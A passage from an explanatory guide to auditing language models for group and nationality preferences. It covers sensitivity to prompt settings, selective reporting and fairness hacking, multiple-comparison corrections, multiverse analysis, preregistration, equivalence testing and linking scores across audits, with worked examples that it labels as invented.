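To compare exchange rates, the researchers divided one outcome's utility by another's in each of the five settings, then divided the largest result by the smallest. The median of these largest-to-smallest ratios, averaged over the five models, was 2.47. The typical change between two settings was smaller, a factor of 1.55. Some of the 2.47 is probably noise, as with any gap between the highest and lowest of several results, and the paraphrase and temperature controls covered only the country rankings, not the exchange rates.

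Readers also can't infer from the figure how far the ratio of ten American lives to one Japanese life would move, because it is a median over all kinds of outcomes, including money and animals, and it compares utilities directly instead of using the fitted curves in *Utility Engineering*. Suppose one Japanese life has a utility of 1.2 in one setting and 1.1 in another, while one American life has a utility of 1.0 in both. The ratio of utilities falls only from 1.2 to 1.1. If both curves have a slope of 0.1, the number of American lives valued the same as one Japanese life falls from exp(0.2/0.1) = 7.4 to exp(0.1/0.1) = 2.7.

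Trhlik and colleagues compared the outcomes about human life with receiving a sum of money. Across the settings, the ratio varied by a factor of 1.84 when the sum was $1 million and 1.93 when it was $100 million.

### The neutral setting is not an average

The neutral setting, which asks a bare question, was the second most unusual across all the outcomes, after the Reddit post, and the most unusual for the outcomes about human life. Those outcomes moved by an average of 3.4 places between the neutral setting and one of the tasks, but only 2.6 places between two tasks. These results don't support treating the answer to a bare question as a default that other settings push up or down by similar amounts.

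The models' written reasoning may partly explain why. With no task, they wrote in a formal, essay-like style and hedged more than in any other setting. They usually reached a verdict in the last third of the text, but around the middle in a news article. So a bare question seems to be a distinct setting, something like an exam question that calls for a cautious answer. An auditor describing a model's typical behaviour would do better to average over several realistic tasks, and should report the neutral result as one more setting.

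More capable models may not be steadier. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most sensitive to the setting in both experiments, and Llama 3.1 8B was the least. Part of this difference could arise because small shifts were easier to detect in Claude, whose choices changed with the order less often than the other models' did in most settings. But that wouldn't explain why Claude's exchange rates also moved furthest, and five models are too few to establish a trend.

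### A minimum set of variations

An auditor with a limited budget can start from one base question and change one feature at a time. The ten versions below use lives saved by nationality as the example and cover the changes that have made the most difference so far.

| Version | Change from the base question | What a different result would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None: one life against one life, forced choice, no reasoning, no task | – |
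| 2 | None, but on another day | The answers are noisy or the service has changed |
| 3 | Add "no preference" | The forced ranking may only break ties |
| 4 | Add "no preference" and offer one life against two | If the model stays neutral, it is following a rule about the topic |
| 5 | Have the model rate each outcome alone | The preference depends on seeing the groups together |
| 6 | Paraphrase without changing the meaning | The result depends on incidental wording |
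| 7 | State what happens to both groups under each option | The model may have read the base question as news |
| 8 | Let the model reason first | The base result describes only quick answers |
| 9 | Put the question in a task the model will really perform | The base result doesn't carry over to that use |
| 10 | Put it in a contrasting task, such as a casual first-person post | The result depends on the kind of text |

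With eleven countries, both orders and ten repeats, most versions take 1,100 calls. Version 4 takes twice as many, because each country in a pair has to be on the larger side once, and version 5 takes 1,100 if the model rates each outcome 100 times. All the versions together take 12,100 calls. In a typical forced-choice version, each country has 200 answers, so its average win rate has a standard error of about 3.5 points, and the difference between two versions has a standard error of about 5 points. A shift of less than ten points for a single country could easily be chance. The auditor should run extra calls on the pairs that the main conclusion depends on.

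Changing one feature at a time can miss combinations, such as a wording that affects the answer only when the model doesn't reason. Testing every combination would catch these but take many more runs. A matched-case audit needs fewer versions because the decision already has a setting. The auditor can repeat the base version, show candidates together and separately, paraphrase the instructions, switch reasoning on and off, and change the role in the prompt.

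An audit should report the result for every version, including any that removed the preference. Suppose GPT-4o picked Japan over the United States in 58% to 81% of answers, depending on the forced-choice version, but chose "no preference" whenever that option was offered and chose to save two Americans over one Japanese person. The auditor could then say that the model leans towards Japan when it has to choose and the options are otherwise equal, but that this lean did not outweigh saving one more life.

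## Detecting selective reporting

Few published audits report every version of the question. Selective reporting means leaving out some of an audit's results because of what they show. It can be deliberate, as when an auditor runs ten versions and publishes only the one with the largest gap. But an honest auditor who runs a single analysis can mislead readers in almost the same way.

### Forking paths

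In *The garden of forking paths*, Gelman and Loken (2013) explain how this happens by comparing four ways of testing a hypothesis. In the table, T is the test result, y is the data, and φ stands for choices such as which cases to exclude and which groups to compare.

| What the researcher does | Notation | Can readers take the p-value at face value? |
|---|---|---|
| Runs the only possible test | T(y) | Yes |
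| Picks one of several tests before seeing the data | T(y; φ) | Yes |
| Runs one test, but would have run another if the data had been different | T(y; φ(y)) | No |
| Runs many tests and reports the best result | T(y; φ_best(y)) | No |

When critics raise the problem of selective reporting, researchers often reply that they ran only one analysis. Gelman and Loken believe them, but point out that a p-value also depends on which analyses the researchers would have run if the data had been different.

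Suppose an auditor expects a model to favour the West and asks it to compare eleven countries. If the Western countries score higher on average, the auditor reports a Western bias. If only the United States scores higher, the auditor reports an American bias and blames the training data. If the rich countries score higher, the auditor attributes the result to wealth, and if the Western countries score lower, the auditor concludes that safety training has overcorrected. The auditor runs only one test in each case, and any of these tests would look sensible in print. If each pattern has a 5% chance of appearing by luck, and the patterns rarely coincide, the auditor has nearly a one-in-five chance of finding a publishable bias in an impartial model.

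Forking paths can also lead to a finding of fairness. Suppose a company's auditor finds that its hiring model accepts fewer Black candidates and suspects a mistake. The auditor finds and removes some badly formatted CVs, and the gap is no longer significant. Removing them may well be right. But the auditor wouldn't have looked for them if the first result had shown no gap, so errors that hide a disparity would go uncorrected.

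### Fairness hacking

*Fairness Hacking* (Meding and Hagendorff, 2023) describes the deliberate version of this problem. In ordinary p-hacking, a researcher tries different analyses until one gives a significant result. In an audit, the desired result may be either a disparity or the lack of one. A developer or employer usually wants to find no disparity, while a plaintiff, a rival company or a campaign group may want to find one. Academics and journalists also have a reason to prefer finding bias, because it makes a better story. A researcher with a new method for removing bias wants a large disparity before using it and none afterwards. People with a political aim may care mostly about which group the model disfavours. They can also be selective about the studies they cite, because *FairFund-Bench* (2026), a test of how models allocate charitable aid, reports that earlier audits contradict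 one another even on the same models.

Meding and Hagendorff trained a model on a US medical survey to predict how much health care patients would use, then compared Black and White patients on twelve fairness metrics. Four pointed to a bias against White people and eight to a bias against Black people. Some of this disagreement may be noise, but the metrics also measure different things. In 2016, the news organisation ProPublica reported that among defendants who did not reoffend, Black people were more likely than White people to get a medium or high risk score from a tool called COMPAS. Its developer, Northpointe, replied that a given score meant about the same chance of reoffending for both races. Both statements can be true, and when two groups reoffend at different rates, an imperfect tool generally can't be fair in both senses. Someone who calculated both measures first could publish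 only the one that suited them, though Meding and Hagendorff don't accuse either side of doing this.

### Counting the possible headlines

An auditor who tests all 55 pairs of eleven countries at the 5% level should expect 55 × 0.05 = 2.75 false positives if the model is impartial. The chance of at least one false positive is 94% in a direct-choice audit, where each pair has its own answers. It is about 68% in an audit that compares eleven separate approval rates, because the 55 gaps share data. Someone who reads only that the model prefers Germans to Brazilians (p = 0.03) can't tell that the auditor had 54 other pairs to choose from.

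Suppose the auditor also has three ways of grouping the countries, four possible baselines, two answer formats and five settings. One audit can then produce 3 × 4 × 2 × 5 = 120 different results, and with an impartial model, six of them would be significant at the 5% level on average. Many of the 120 share data, so false positives tend to cluster, and an auditor could easily mistake a cluster for confirmation. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) identifies sampling settings, retries and the rules for reading the model's replies as further choices that multiply in this way.

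Auditors also choose the statistical method. Ceross and Zhu simulated 2,000 audits of whether updating a model had changed its disparities. They analysed the same data with two kinds of bootstrap interval, which had equal widths but different positions. Switching from the first to the second raised the number of correct conclusive verdicts from 78 to 376 and the number of wrong ones from 3 to 43, so the share of conclusive verdicts that were wrong rose from 4% to 10%. An auditor who wants a definite answer has a reason to prefer the second method.

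AI has made it much easier to search through analyses. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026), AI agents produced 4,392 analyses of one survey question about immigration and welfare, none with major methodological errors. Pooling all the countries favoured positive conclusions (odds ratio 1.4), while looking only at changes within each country favoured negative ones (0.75). Agents with opposing personas tended to choose different analyses. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (2026) found that explicit or repeated encouragement in the prompt could shift the agents' conclusions substantially, and recommends publishing the exact prompts along with the code and data.

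### Correcting for many tests

The simplest remedy for multiple tests is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% level by the number of tests. With 55 pairs, a result would need a p-value below 0.0009. The Holm and Benjamini-Hochberg procedures are less strict. Both rank the p-values from smallest to largest and give each rank its own threshold. For rank k out of m tests, the thresholds are

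Holm: 0.05 / (m − k + 1)

Benjamini-Hochberg: 0.05 × k / m

The table applies them to invented results for six pairs of groups.

| Rank | p-value | Holm threshold | Benjamini-Hochberg threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.0083 | 0.0083 |
| 2 | 0.009 | 0.0100 | 0.0167 |
| 3 | 0.012 | 0.0125 | 0.0250 |
| 4 | 0.021 | 0.0167 | 0.0333 |
| 5 | 0.046 | 0.0250 | 0.0417 |
| 6 | 0.300 | 0.0500 | 0.0500 |

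Under Holm's procedure, the auditor works down the list and stops at the first p-value above its threshold, which leaves three significant pairs. Under Benjamini-Hochberg, the auditor finds the last row whose p-value is within its threshold and counts every pair down to that row as significant, which gives four. Bonferroni would leave one pair, and no correction would leave five.

Holm's procedure limits the chance of even one false positive to 5%, so it suits a public claim about a named group. Benjamini-Hochberg is better for listing pairs to examine further. It limits the expected share of false positives among the significant results to 5%, provided the tests are independent or related in certain ways.

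Vohra and Ravikiran show how to report a result that loses significance after correction. When their five models rated job applicants one at a time, Black candidates scored 0.047 points higher than White candidates on a five-point scale, with a 95% interval from 0.002 to 0.092. Reported alone, this difference could have been presented as a main finding. It was no longer significant after a Benjamini-Hochberg correction for all 36 planned comparisons, but they published the difference anyway and acknowledged that it would fit a small, consistent advantage for Black candidates.

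A correction for multiple comparisons can also help someone hide a disparity. The medical survey that Meding and Hagendorff used had 134 attributes with two groups each, and correcting for all of them made the intervals about 1.8 times as wide. The racial gap in error rates was 6.4 points, with an interval of 2.7 to 10.1 before the correction and −0.4 to 13.1 after it, so the gap was no longer significant. This correction is right for an auditor who searched all 134 attributes for bias, but one who had planned to test only race wouldn't need it. A company could therefore make a racial gap look insignificant by also testing 133 attributes that nobody had asked about.

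Readers can't correct for multiple tests unless they know how many there were. A p-value of 0.01 that is the best of 120 attempts doesn't meet the Bonferroni threshold of 0.0004. When the auditor's choice of analysis depends on the data (the "forking paths" problem), even the auditor doesn't know the number, because it includes tests they would have run if the data had been different.

Corrections don't fix flawed comparisons either. When Vohra and Ravikiran reworded their instructions for a subset of cases, Black candidates were 0.32 points behind in the raw figures because Black and White names had ended up on different applications. Once they compared like with like, the effect of the new wording was only −0.01 points.

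### Multiverse analysis and specification curves

Instead of correcting one result for all the others, an auditor can publish them all. Steegen et al. (2016), in *Increasing transparency*, proposed multiverse analysis as a way to do this. They demonstrated it on a study of 275 women, which had reported that fertility was linked to lower religiosity in single women and higher religiosity in women in relationships (p = 0.012). The method has five steps:

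1. List every arbitrary choice and the reasonable options for each. Steegen et al. identified five choices, such as which days of the menstrual cycle count as fertile and whether a woman who is dating counts as single. Where possible, they took the options from earlier papers by the same research group. This gave 5 × 2 × 3 × 3 × 2 = 180 combinations.
2. Remove the combinations that contradict themselves, which left 120.
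3. Run the same analysis on every remaining combination.
4. Show all the results. Only 7 of the 120 were significant, about as many as chance would produce on average.
5. Identify the choices that change the conclusion.

In 2020, Uri Simonsohn, Joseph Simmons and Leif Nelson published a closely related method called specification curve analysis. A specification is one combination of choices. The researcher sorts the specifications by the size of their estimates, plots the estimates as a rising curve, and marks the options used for each estimate below the curve. According to FORRT's glossary entry *Multiverse analysis*, the two methods differ mainly in their display, since multiverse analyses typically use histograms and grids.

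*When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026) describes a useful way to read such a curve. A specification "survives" if its estimate has the same sign as the published one and is significant at the 5% level. Suppose an auditor reports that a model favours people from rich countries, and 46 of the 120 possible specifications survive (the numbers are invented). The reader then compares survival rates between the options for each choice.

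| Choice | Options | Survival rate for each option |
|---|---|---|
| Answer format | Forced choice; "no preference" allowed | 70%; 7% |
| Setting | No task; news article; essay; Reddit post; vlog | 58%; 42%; 42%; 29%; 21% |
| Grouping of countries | Three versions | 40%; 40%; 35% |
| Baseline | Four versions | 40%; 40%; 37%; 37% |

Here the result depends very little on the grouping or the baseline and almost entirely on the answer format, as it did when Khan and colleagues offered GPT-4o a neutral answer. The auditor has decent support for a claim about forced choices but very little for a general claim.

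The auditor can shuffle the group labels repeatedly, as in the test for gaps between groups, and count how often at least 46 of the 120 analyses survive. Comparing the 46 directly with the six that chance would produce on average would be wrong, because the analyses share data.

### How far scores move

In *One Model Many Scores*, Simson, Pfisterer and Kern (2023) trained 61,440 models to predict which low-income Americans had public health insurance. They then scored the same predictions from each model in 28 ways. They varied whether they kept the racial groups separate or compared White people with everyone else, whether they dropped certain groups, and which of seven populations they used, such as San Francisco residents or US citizens. The score was the largest racial gap in true positive or false positive rates, so 0 meant equal rates and 1 meant the widest possible gap.

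For 94.51% of the models, the highest and lowest scores were at least 0.9 apart, and for 5.80% they were 0 and 1. One model with a typical amount of variation scored 0.638 on the researchers' standard evaluation and a perfect 0 on another.

This is strong evidence that a dishonest auditor could get almost any score, but it probably exaggerates the uncertainty in a careful audit. The smallest racial group made up about 0.01% of the training data. When a test set includes so few members of a group, one or two people can move the group's error rate from 0% to 100%, and the score uses the largest gap between any two groups. Confidence intervals would probably show that many of the extreme scores were noise.

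The researchers also found that auditors can learn what they need from a small part of a large multiverse. In their analysis of how the models' design affected fairness, a random 1% of the combinations was enough to identify the most important choices.

*BiAxisBias* (Gan, Dong and Li, 2026) is the closest equivalent for language models. It tested eight models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on 200 statements about stereotypes, using 401 prompt templates that varied the task, role, perspective and tone. A separate test turned the same statements into four kinds of task and ranked the models by how often they chose the stereotyped answer. Of the 28 pairs of models, 9 changed order at least once. A company could therefore often find a task on which its model looked less biased than a rival's.

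Three paraphrases of a question changed the model's answer in 10.5% of cases, but asking the identical question three times changed it in 6.3%, so not all the variation came from the prompts.

Gan and colleagues also tested how to allocate 200 answers per model. The estimate from a single template differed from the average score across the main templates by 10.63 points, while spreading the answers at random over many templates reduced the error to 1.86. However, the smaller error doesn't show that the average matches how the models behave in real use. The main experiment varied one feature at a time, so it isn't a full multiverse analysis.

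In *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models*, Cummins (2025) found a similar spread in research that uses models to imitate survey respondents. When he repeated one published study with 66 configurations, the correlation between the patterns in the simulated and human answers ranged from 0.23 to 0.84.

### Does the average mean anything?

Critics object that a multiverse mixes good analyses with bad ones, so its average means little. In the invented audit, 38% of the analyses survive. If the auditor added another answer format with a neutral option and it gave the same results as the existing one, the rate would fall to 28%, even though the model's behavior had not changed. A developer could hide a real bias this way. *Agentic Path Maps* (2026) warns that too many alternatives, or poorly justified ones, can hide meaningful effects. *Crowdsourcing multiverse analyses*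 proposes collecting analysis options from a crowd of researchers, because a single team can selectively add or omit them.

Some analyses are wrong. Suppose an auditor of real hiring decisions adjusts for a "communication score" that the model gave each applicant. If the applicant's name influenced that score, the adjustment removes part of the bias the auditor is looking for. Giving this analysis the same weight as the others would make a real bias look fragile.

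*A Multiverse of Good and Bad Controls* (2026) replies that researchers should keep the multiverse but include only analyses that fit a causal account someone would defend. They should also report how much of the disagreement in results comes from differences between those accounts. The paper applied this rule to three well-known multiverses that had made published results look fragile. One result still looked fragile, another had seemed unstable because of analyses that no account justified, and the rule reversed the verdict of fragility on the third. These are only three cases, but they show that the objection matters in practice and that careful selection can answer much of it.

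An auditor won't always be able to settle which analyses belong. Short et al. (2026) point out in *Multicurious* that researchers' choices are often defensible but rarely have a strong basis in theory. The auditor can still report the results for each option and leave out the average. In the invented audit, the survival rates of 70% and 7% for the two answer formats are much more informative than the overall 38%.

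### What to check in a published audit

A reader can check for several signs of selective reporting without rerunning the audit. None proves that the auditor hid a result, but each is a good reason to ask for the raw answers.

Readers should first check whether an audit explains its choice of groups. If it covers nine countries and the same team's earlier work covered eleven, they should ask why the other two were left out. They should check the choice of models just as carefully. *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* (Himmelreich, 2026) re-examined a study that had compared two models and concluded that reasoning made OpenAI's models more utilitarian. The study had left out GPT-4o-mini, which doesn't reason before answering but gave the utilitarian answer to the trolley problem 99% of the time.

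An audit that uses a single baseline should explain the choice and publish the raw counts, so that readers can try the others.

Missing pairs are easy to count. An audit of n groups has n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so a paper that lists eleven countries and discusses twelve pairs has left out 43. Similarly, if the design calls for 1,100 answers and the paper analyses 1,040, it should account for the other 60.

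Those missing answers are often refusals that the auditor dropped, as the Center for AI Safety does for its dashboard. When Himmelreich asked GPT-4o whether to pull the lever in the trolley problem, it said yes 14% of the time and no 17% of the time, and otherwise refused or gave no clear answer. Dropping those other responses would raise the "yes" rate to 45%. With two other wordings, GPT-4o nearly always answered, and said yes at least 99% of the time.

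Readers of an audit need the refusal rate for each group or pair so they can count every refusal as a choice of one group, and then as a choice of the other. If the model picks group A in 40% of answers, picks group B in 25% and refuses in 35%, A's true share could be anywhere from 40% to 75%, so the audit can't establish which group the model prefers.

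## Preregistering an audit

Readers of a finished audit can count the missing pairs but not the analyses that the auditor tried and dropped. To preregister an audit, the auditor files a dated public record of the design, hypotheses and decision rules before collecting any data. The choice of test then doesn't depend on the results, so readers don't have to discount the p-value for unreported analyses.

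van Miltenburg, van der Lee and Krahmer (2021), in *Preregistering NLP research*, describe the routine. Researchers enter their plan on a site such as the Open Science Framework or AsPredicted, which stamps it with the date. They follow the plan as closely as they can and explain any changes in the paper. They can still run other analyses if they label them exploratory, which means that these suggest hypotheses instead of testing them.

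A researcher who preregisters a study can still leave it unpublished if the results are disappointing. Registered reports remove most of the reason to do so. The journal reviews the plan before the researchers collect data. If it accepts the plan, it commits to publishing the paper whatever the results, as long as the researchers follow the agreed methods. The journal *Cortex* launched the format in 2013, and over 300 journals now offer it, according to *Practical routes to preregistration*.

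### Effects in medicine and psychology

*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large heart trials funded by the US government. None of the 30 trials published before 2000 was preregistered, and 17 of them (57%) reported a significant benefit on their main outcome. All 25 later trials were preregistered, and only 2 (8%) did. Other things also changed around 2000, and effective new heart drugs may have become harder to find. But 12 of the 25 later trials showed a significant benefit on some other outcome, so the researchers could have reported many more successes if they had been free to choose the main outcome afterwards.

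In psychology, *An Excess of Positive Results* found that the results supported the first hypothesis in 96% of 152 ordinary papers and 44% of 71 registered reports. Researchers may prefer registered reports when they expect a null result, but this probably can't explain the whole gap.

The evidence for preregistration without prior review is much weaker. *Preregistration in practice* (van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues, 2023) matched 193 preregistered psychology studies with 193 similar studies that were not preregistered. On average, 69% of the results in a preregistered study were positive, against 68% in the others. The preregistered studies did have larger samples, with a median of 216 participants against 116. The rates were also close in acupuncture trials, where *Trial registration as a safeguard against outcome reporting bias and spin?* found significant main outcomes in 53%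 of registered trials and 56% of unregistered ones.

One likely reason is that many researchers write vague plans or depart from them without saying so. PLOS Blogs' *Study Preregistration and Avoiding the Methods Fetish/Demonization Trap* reports that only three of the first 27 studies to earn a preregistration badge from the journal *Psychological Science* had followed their plans fully or disclosed every departure. It also reports that in economics, registration alone made no difference to signs of p-hacking, but a full analysis plan seemed to reduce them.

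Detailed forms help researchers write more specific preregistrations. *Ensuring the quality and specificity of preregistrations* compared 53 plans written on a form with specific instructions to 53 written on an open-ended form. If you pick one plan of each kind at random, the plan from the detailed form restricts the researcher's choices more about three times out of four. Readers should also check the registration date, because researchers sometimes register late. In *Discrepancies between pre-specified and reported primary outcomes*, 63 of 312 registered trials in gastroenterology and hepatology journals were registered retrospectively.

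### What is different about language models

An auditor can run a whole study of a language model in an afternoon, look at the results and then file a plan that predicts them, which is impossible in a clinical trial because nobody can know the results before the first patient enrols. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* points out that another run takes seconds and costs pennies, and that the published paper may show no sign of it. The paper demonstrates the danger with 2,430 versions of an experiment on anchoring, the effect of an arbitrary number on a later estimate. Depending on the version, the models showed strong anchoring, none or the reverse, so a researcher who had seen all the results could have written a plan that predicted any of them.

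Hosted models create a different problem, because a provider can change or withdraw a model after the audit is planned but before it starts, or partway through.

Auditors also know a lot about the likely results. Anyone planning a nationality audit has probably read about GPT-4o's forced-choice ranking and the neutral answers it gave Khan and colleagues, so predicting either result again carries little risk of being wrong. Newer models may also have been trained on discussions of these audits.

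An auditor can't prove that they didn't run the audit before registering it, but they can make an earlier run less useful. The most thorough way to do this is to wait for a new model. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) proposes developing the procedure on current models, registering it with a list of eligible model families, and running it on the first eligible model released afterwards.

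The researchers tested this on two tasks with known answers. In one, models judged whether AI had written peer reviews from 2020, when presumably no reviewer had used it. In the other, models read two days of a person's food diary and judged which day had fewer calories; the correct answer was the second day about half the time. Across 11 configurations and 20 models, when a configuration produced a false effect on one model, the effect did not appear on the next model in 73.9% of cases for the reviews and 72.7% for the diaries. The researchers then preregistered their own experiment, and six of the seven configurations that had produced a false effect on the previous model did not produce it on the first new one, Grok 4.20.

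The diary result is weaker than it looks. The threshold for a false effect was 53% of 100 pairs of days. A model guessing at random would reach this about 31% of the time, so a fresh attempt would miss it about 69% of the time. New diaries might therefore have blocked the false results nearly as often as a new model did.

Waiting also doesn't help an auditor who has to judge a model that a hospital already uses, but the auditor can test it on material that was held back. A colleague could write 60 wordings of the question, give the auditor 20 to practise on, and keep the other 40 until the run. The auditor could also choose the countries with a random seed drawn after the filing date, such as winning lottery numbers. An auditor who had secretly tried hundreds of prompts might still know the general trend, but couldn't tune the prompt to the countries and wordings in the test.

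Four other measures are cheap:

- Declare the pilot, including how many prompts and models the auditor tried. Trying fifteen prompts isn't misconduct, but the one that survives may be the one that gave the expected answer. Rajput and colleagues left their pilot out of the tests of Jev, and froze their materials and decision rules before the main run.
- Name the exact version of the model, and say what happens if it changes. The plan for the last study in *What Does a Harness Repair?* (2026) even names the graphics card and driver, and any recorded deviation downgrades every claim to "descriptive only".
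- Publish a hash of the code and prompts with the plan. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if anyone edits the file. It proves that the files are the original ones, but not that nobody had run them.
- Have a second team carry out the plan from its own account and publish the raw answers. The first team then can't run the study five times and report the best run.

### Objections to preregistration

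Van Miltenburg and colleagues found only four papers that mentioned preregistration in the main archive of language-processing research. They argued that preregistration would separate tests from exploration, and that registered reports would get more negative results published. In their experience, preregistration added little work. *A survey on how preregistration affects the research workflow* (Sarafoglou, Kovacs and colleagues, 2022) covered 355 researchers. Many of them thought preregistration improved their projects, but the paper's subtitle, "better science but more work", suggests that it also added work.

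*A Two-Sided Discussion of Preregistration of NLP Research* (Søgaard, Hershcovich and de Lhoneux, 2023) presents the case against preregistration as a dialogue. It objects that researchers can explore first and register only what worked, and that a public plan lets a team claim a topic before doing the work and gives that team a prediction to defend. Requiring a plan may also push researchers towards safe ideas, though *Questionable Research Practices, Low Statistical Power, and Other Obstacles to Replicability* reports some evidence against this. When 353 researchers assessed 29 registered reports and 57 ordinary papers, they rated the registered reports as more rigorous and no less novel.

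Søgaard and colleagues would require preregistration only for research that tests a hypothesis and could do serious harm if its result were false. They give legal and medical decision support as examples of high-risk applications. Many audits of group preferences meet both conditions, so even their sceptical position supports preregistering an audit of a hiring or triage model. They also argue that the field corrects its mistakes quickly, but a striking ratio between how much a model values the lives of two nationalities can reach the public before anyone has repeated the experiment.

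Szollosi and colleagues made a more basic objection in *Is Preregistration Worthwhile?* (2020). They argue that a statistical test is only as informative as the link between the statistics and the theory, and that registering a plan does not strengthen a weak link. They also see little reason to expect that writing a plan will lead researchers to better theories.

Preregistering an audit doesn't make it valid. An auditor could register every detail of the forced choice between Japanese and American lives, follow the plan exactly, and still not know whether the ratio indicates how the model would act. *Preregistration is hard, and worthwhile* describes a narrower purpose, which is to reduce flexibility that researchers don't notice. In a criticism of preregistration quoted by Lakens (2025), Szollosi and colleagues say that "theories, not random selection, dictate what comparisons are necessary".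 But audits rarely have such a theory. The idea of a group preference doesn't determine which of 55 pairs of countries to compare, so an auditor without a plan can choose after seeing the answers.

Another risk is what the psychologist E.J. Wagenmakers calls "model myopia", in which researchers register a single analysis and never find out how fragile it is. An auditor can avoid this by registering a multiverse analysis.

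### Testing for "no preference"

Søgaard and colleagues also point out that negative results are harder to establish than positive ones. An auditor who finds no significant gap may have collected too few answers. Suppose the estimated gap is −2 points with a standard error of 4. The gap isn't significant, but the 90% interval runs from about −9 to +5, so the model could still have a substantial preference.

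An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof. The auditor first sets a margin m, the smallest difference that matters, and then tests whether the gap d is reliably above −m and reliably below +m:

(d + m)/SE > t and (d − m)/SE < −t

Here SE is the standard error and t is the critical value for a one-sided test at the 5% level, about 1.65 in large samples. The gap passes both tests exactly when its 90% interval lies entirely between −m and +m. The auditor has to set the margin before seeing the data, because almost any result passes if the margin is wide enough.

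The table shows the possible verdicts for a claim that a model disfavours Americans, with a margin of 5 points. The results are invented.

| 90% interval for the gap (points) | Verdict |
|---|---|
| −11.7 to −6.3 | The model disfavours Americans by enough to matter |
| −6.7 to −1.3 | The model disfavours Americans, but perhaps by too little to matter |
| −4.7 to +0.7 | The model has no preference large enough to matter |
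| −5.2 to +0.2 | Inconclusive |

An interval from −3.5 to −0.5 would also get the third verdict. The preference would probably be real, but too small to matter by the auditor's own standard.

### A registration for a nationality audit

The following plan is for a small audit of one model. The details of the pilot are invented.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | When patients from two countries need the same scarce medicine, the model gives Americans a lower chance of treatment than patients from the other countries on the list. |
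| What the auditor already knows | In earlier audits, GPT-4o valued Americans least of eleven nationalities in a forced choice, but chose "no preference" when it could. The pilot used 20 wordings, three countries and 600 calls. The main test excludes all of these wordings, countries and answers. |
| Model | One dated version, with the provider's default temperature and reasoning settings. The script stops if the version changes. If the provider withdraws it before the run ends, the auditor starts again with the successor named in the plan. |
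| Groups and source | The United States and ten other UN members with over 10 million people, two from each of the UN's five regional groups. A lottery held after the filing date supplies the random seed. |
| Baseline | The average of the ten other countries, with equal weights. |
| Option list | "Treat the ten patients from the United States", "treat the ten patients from [country]" and "let a coin decide". The countries appear in both orders, and the coin is always last. |
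| Answer format | One letter, after any reasoning that the model does by default. |
| Wordings and settings | 40 held-out wordings, each with no task and as part of a hospital memo. With ten countries and two orders, this makes 1,600 calls. |
| Score | 1 if the model treats the Americans, 0 if it treats the others, and 0.5 for the coin. The auditor averages the scores for each wording and then across wordings. The gap is this average, as a percentage, minus 50. |
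| Smallest difference that matters | 5 points. Americans would then have a 45% chance of treatment and the others 55%, a ratio of 0.82, close to the four-fifths threshold. |
| Decision rule | The four verdicts in the previous table, with a corresponding verdict if the model favours Americans. |
| Refusals | The auditor resends calls that fail for technical reasons, but not refusals. A refusal scores 0.5. The auditor then recalculates the gap with every refusal scored as 1, and again as 0. If the verdict changes, the result is inconclusive. |
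| Exploratory analyses | Results for each country and setting, a comparison of rich and poor countries, a forced choice without the coin, and choices between ten Americans and twenty others, and the reverse. |
| Deviations | The auditor lists every change with its date and reason. An analysis changed after the auditor has seen any answers becomes exploratory. |

The equivalence test determines how many wordings the audit needs. If the averages for individual wordings have a standard deviation of 10 points, which the pilot can check, 40 wordings give a standard error of 1.6 points and a 90% interval of about ±2.7 points. A model with no preference would then get the "no preference" verdict about 85% of the time. With only ten wordings, the interval would be about ±5.8 points, which is wider than the margin, so the audit could never establish that the model had no preference. If the pilot shows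 a larger spread, the auditor should add wordings before filing the plan, because adding them after an inconclusive result would give the auditor a second chance at the desired verdict.

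## Making audits comparable across researchers

Two auditors can each follow a preregistered plan exactly and still publish scores that can't be compared directly, because each score is relative to the average of that auditor's pool. Suppose one auditor reports that a model gives Canada a score of 0.90, and another reports that the same model gives Norway 0.70. If the countries in the second pool were more popular with the model on average, the model may prefer Norway despite its lower score.

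Ranks are also hard to compare across audits because the size of one place depends on how many countries are ranked. One place is 6.7% of the 15-country ranking by Trhlik and colleagues, but only 0.5% of the 197-country ranking by Kerche and colleagues. A country that rose three places in both audits therefore moved much further, relative to the length of the ranking, in the shorter one. Disparity ratios are also comparable only if both audits used the same baseline.

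### Linking two audits with anchor items

Examiners face this problem when two groups of students sit different exams. They usually solve it by putting some of the same questions, called anchor items, in both exams. The students' marks on these questions show how much of the difference in results comes from the exams and how much from the students. Auditors can apply this method, called common-item linking, by including some of the same groups in each comparison set.

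In the invented example below, two auditors give the same model the same prompt with the same settings. Each auditor compares five countries in pairs, fits Bradley-Terry strengths and sets their average to zero. The audits have three countries in common.

| Country | Audit 1 | Audit 2 | Difference | Audit 2 on audit 1's scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan (anchor) | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Brazil (anchor) | 0.10 | −0.25 | 0.35 | 0.15 |
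| Kenya (anchor) | −0.50 | −0.95 | 0.45 | −0.55 |
| Canada | 0.90 | – | – | – |
| Russia | −1.10 | – | – | – |
| Norway | – | 0.70 | – | 1.10 |
| Portugal | – | 0.30 | – | 0.70 |

The anchors score 0.40 lower on average in audit 2 because that audit compared them with alternatives the model favors more. Adding 0.40 to every score in audit 2 puts Norway at 1.10, ahead of Canada. The linked scores predict that the model would pick Norway over Canada 55% of the time, while the original scores predict 45%.

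Linking also adds noise. If each strength has a standard error of 0.1, the standard error is about 0.08 for the average difference across three anchors and about 0.16 for Norway's lead of 0.20. Linking therefore removes the evidence that the model prefers Canada but provides little evidence that it prefers Norway. Around 800 questions comparing the two countries directly would probably settle which one it prefers.

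### When the anchors move

The method assumes that the gaps between anchors, such as the gap between Japan and Norway, are the same in both audits. The differences in the table are all close to 0.40, which fits this assumption.

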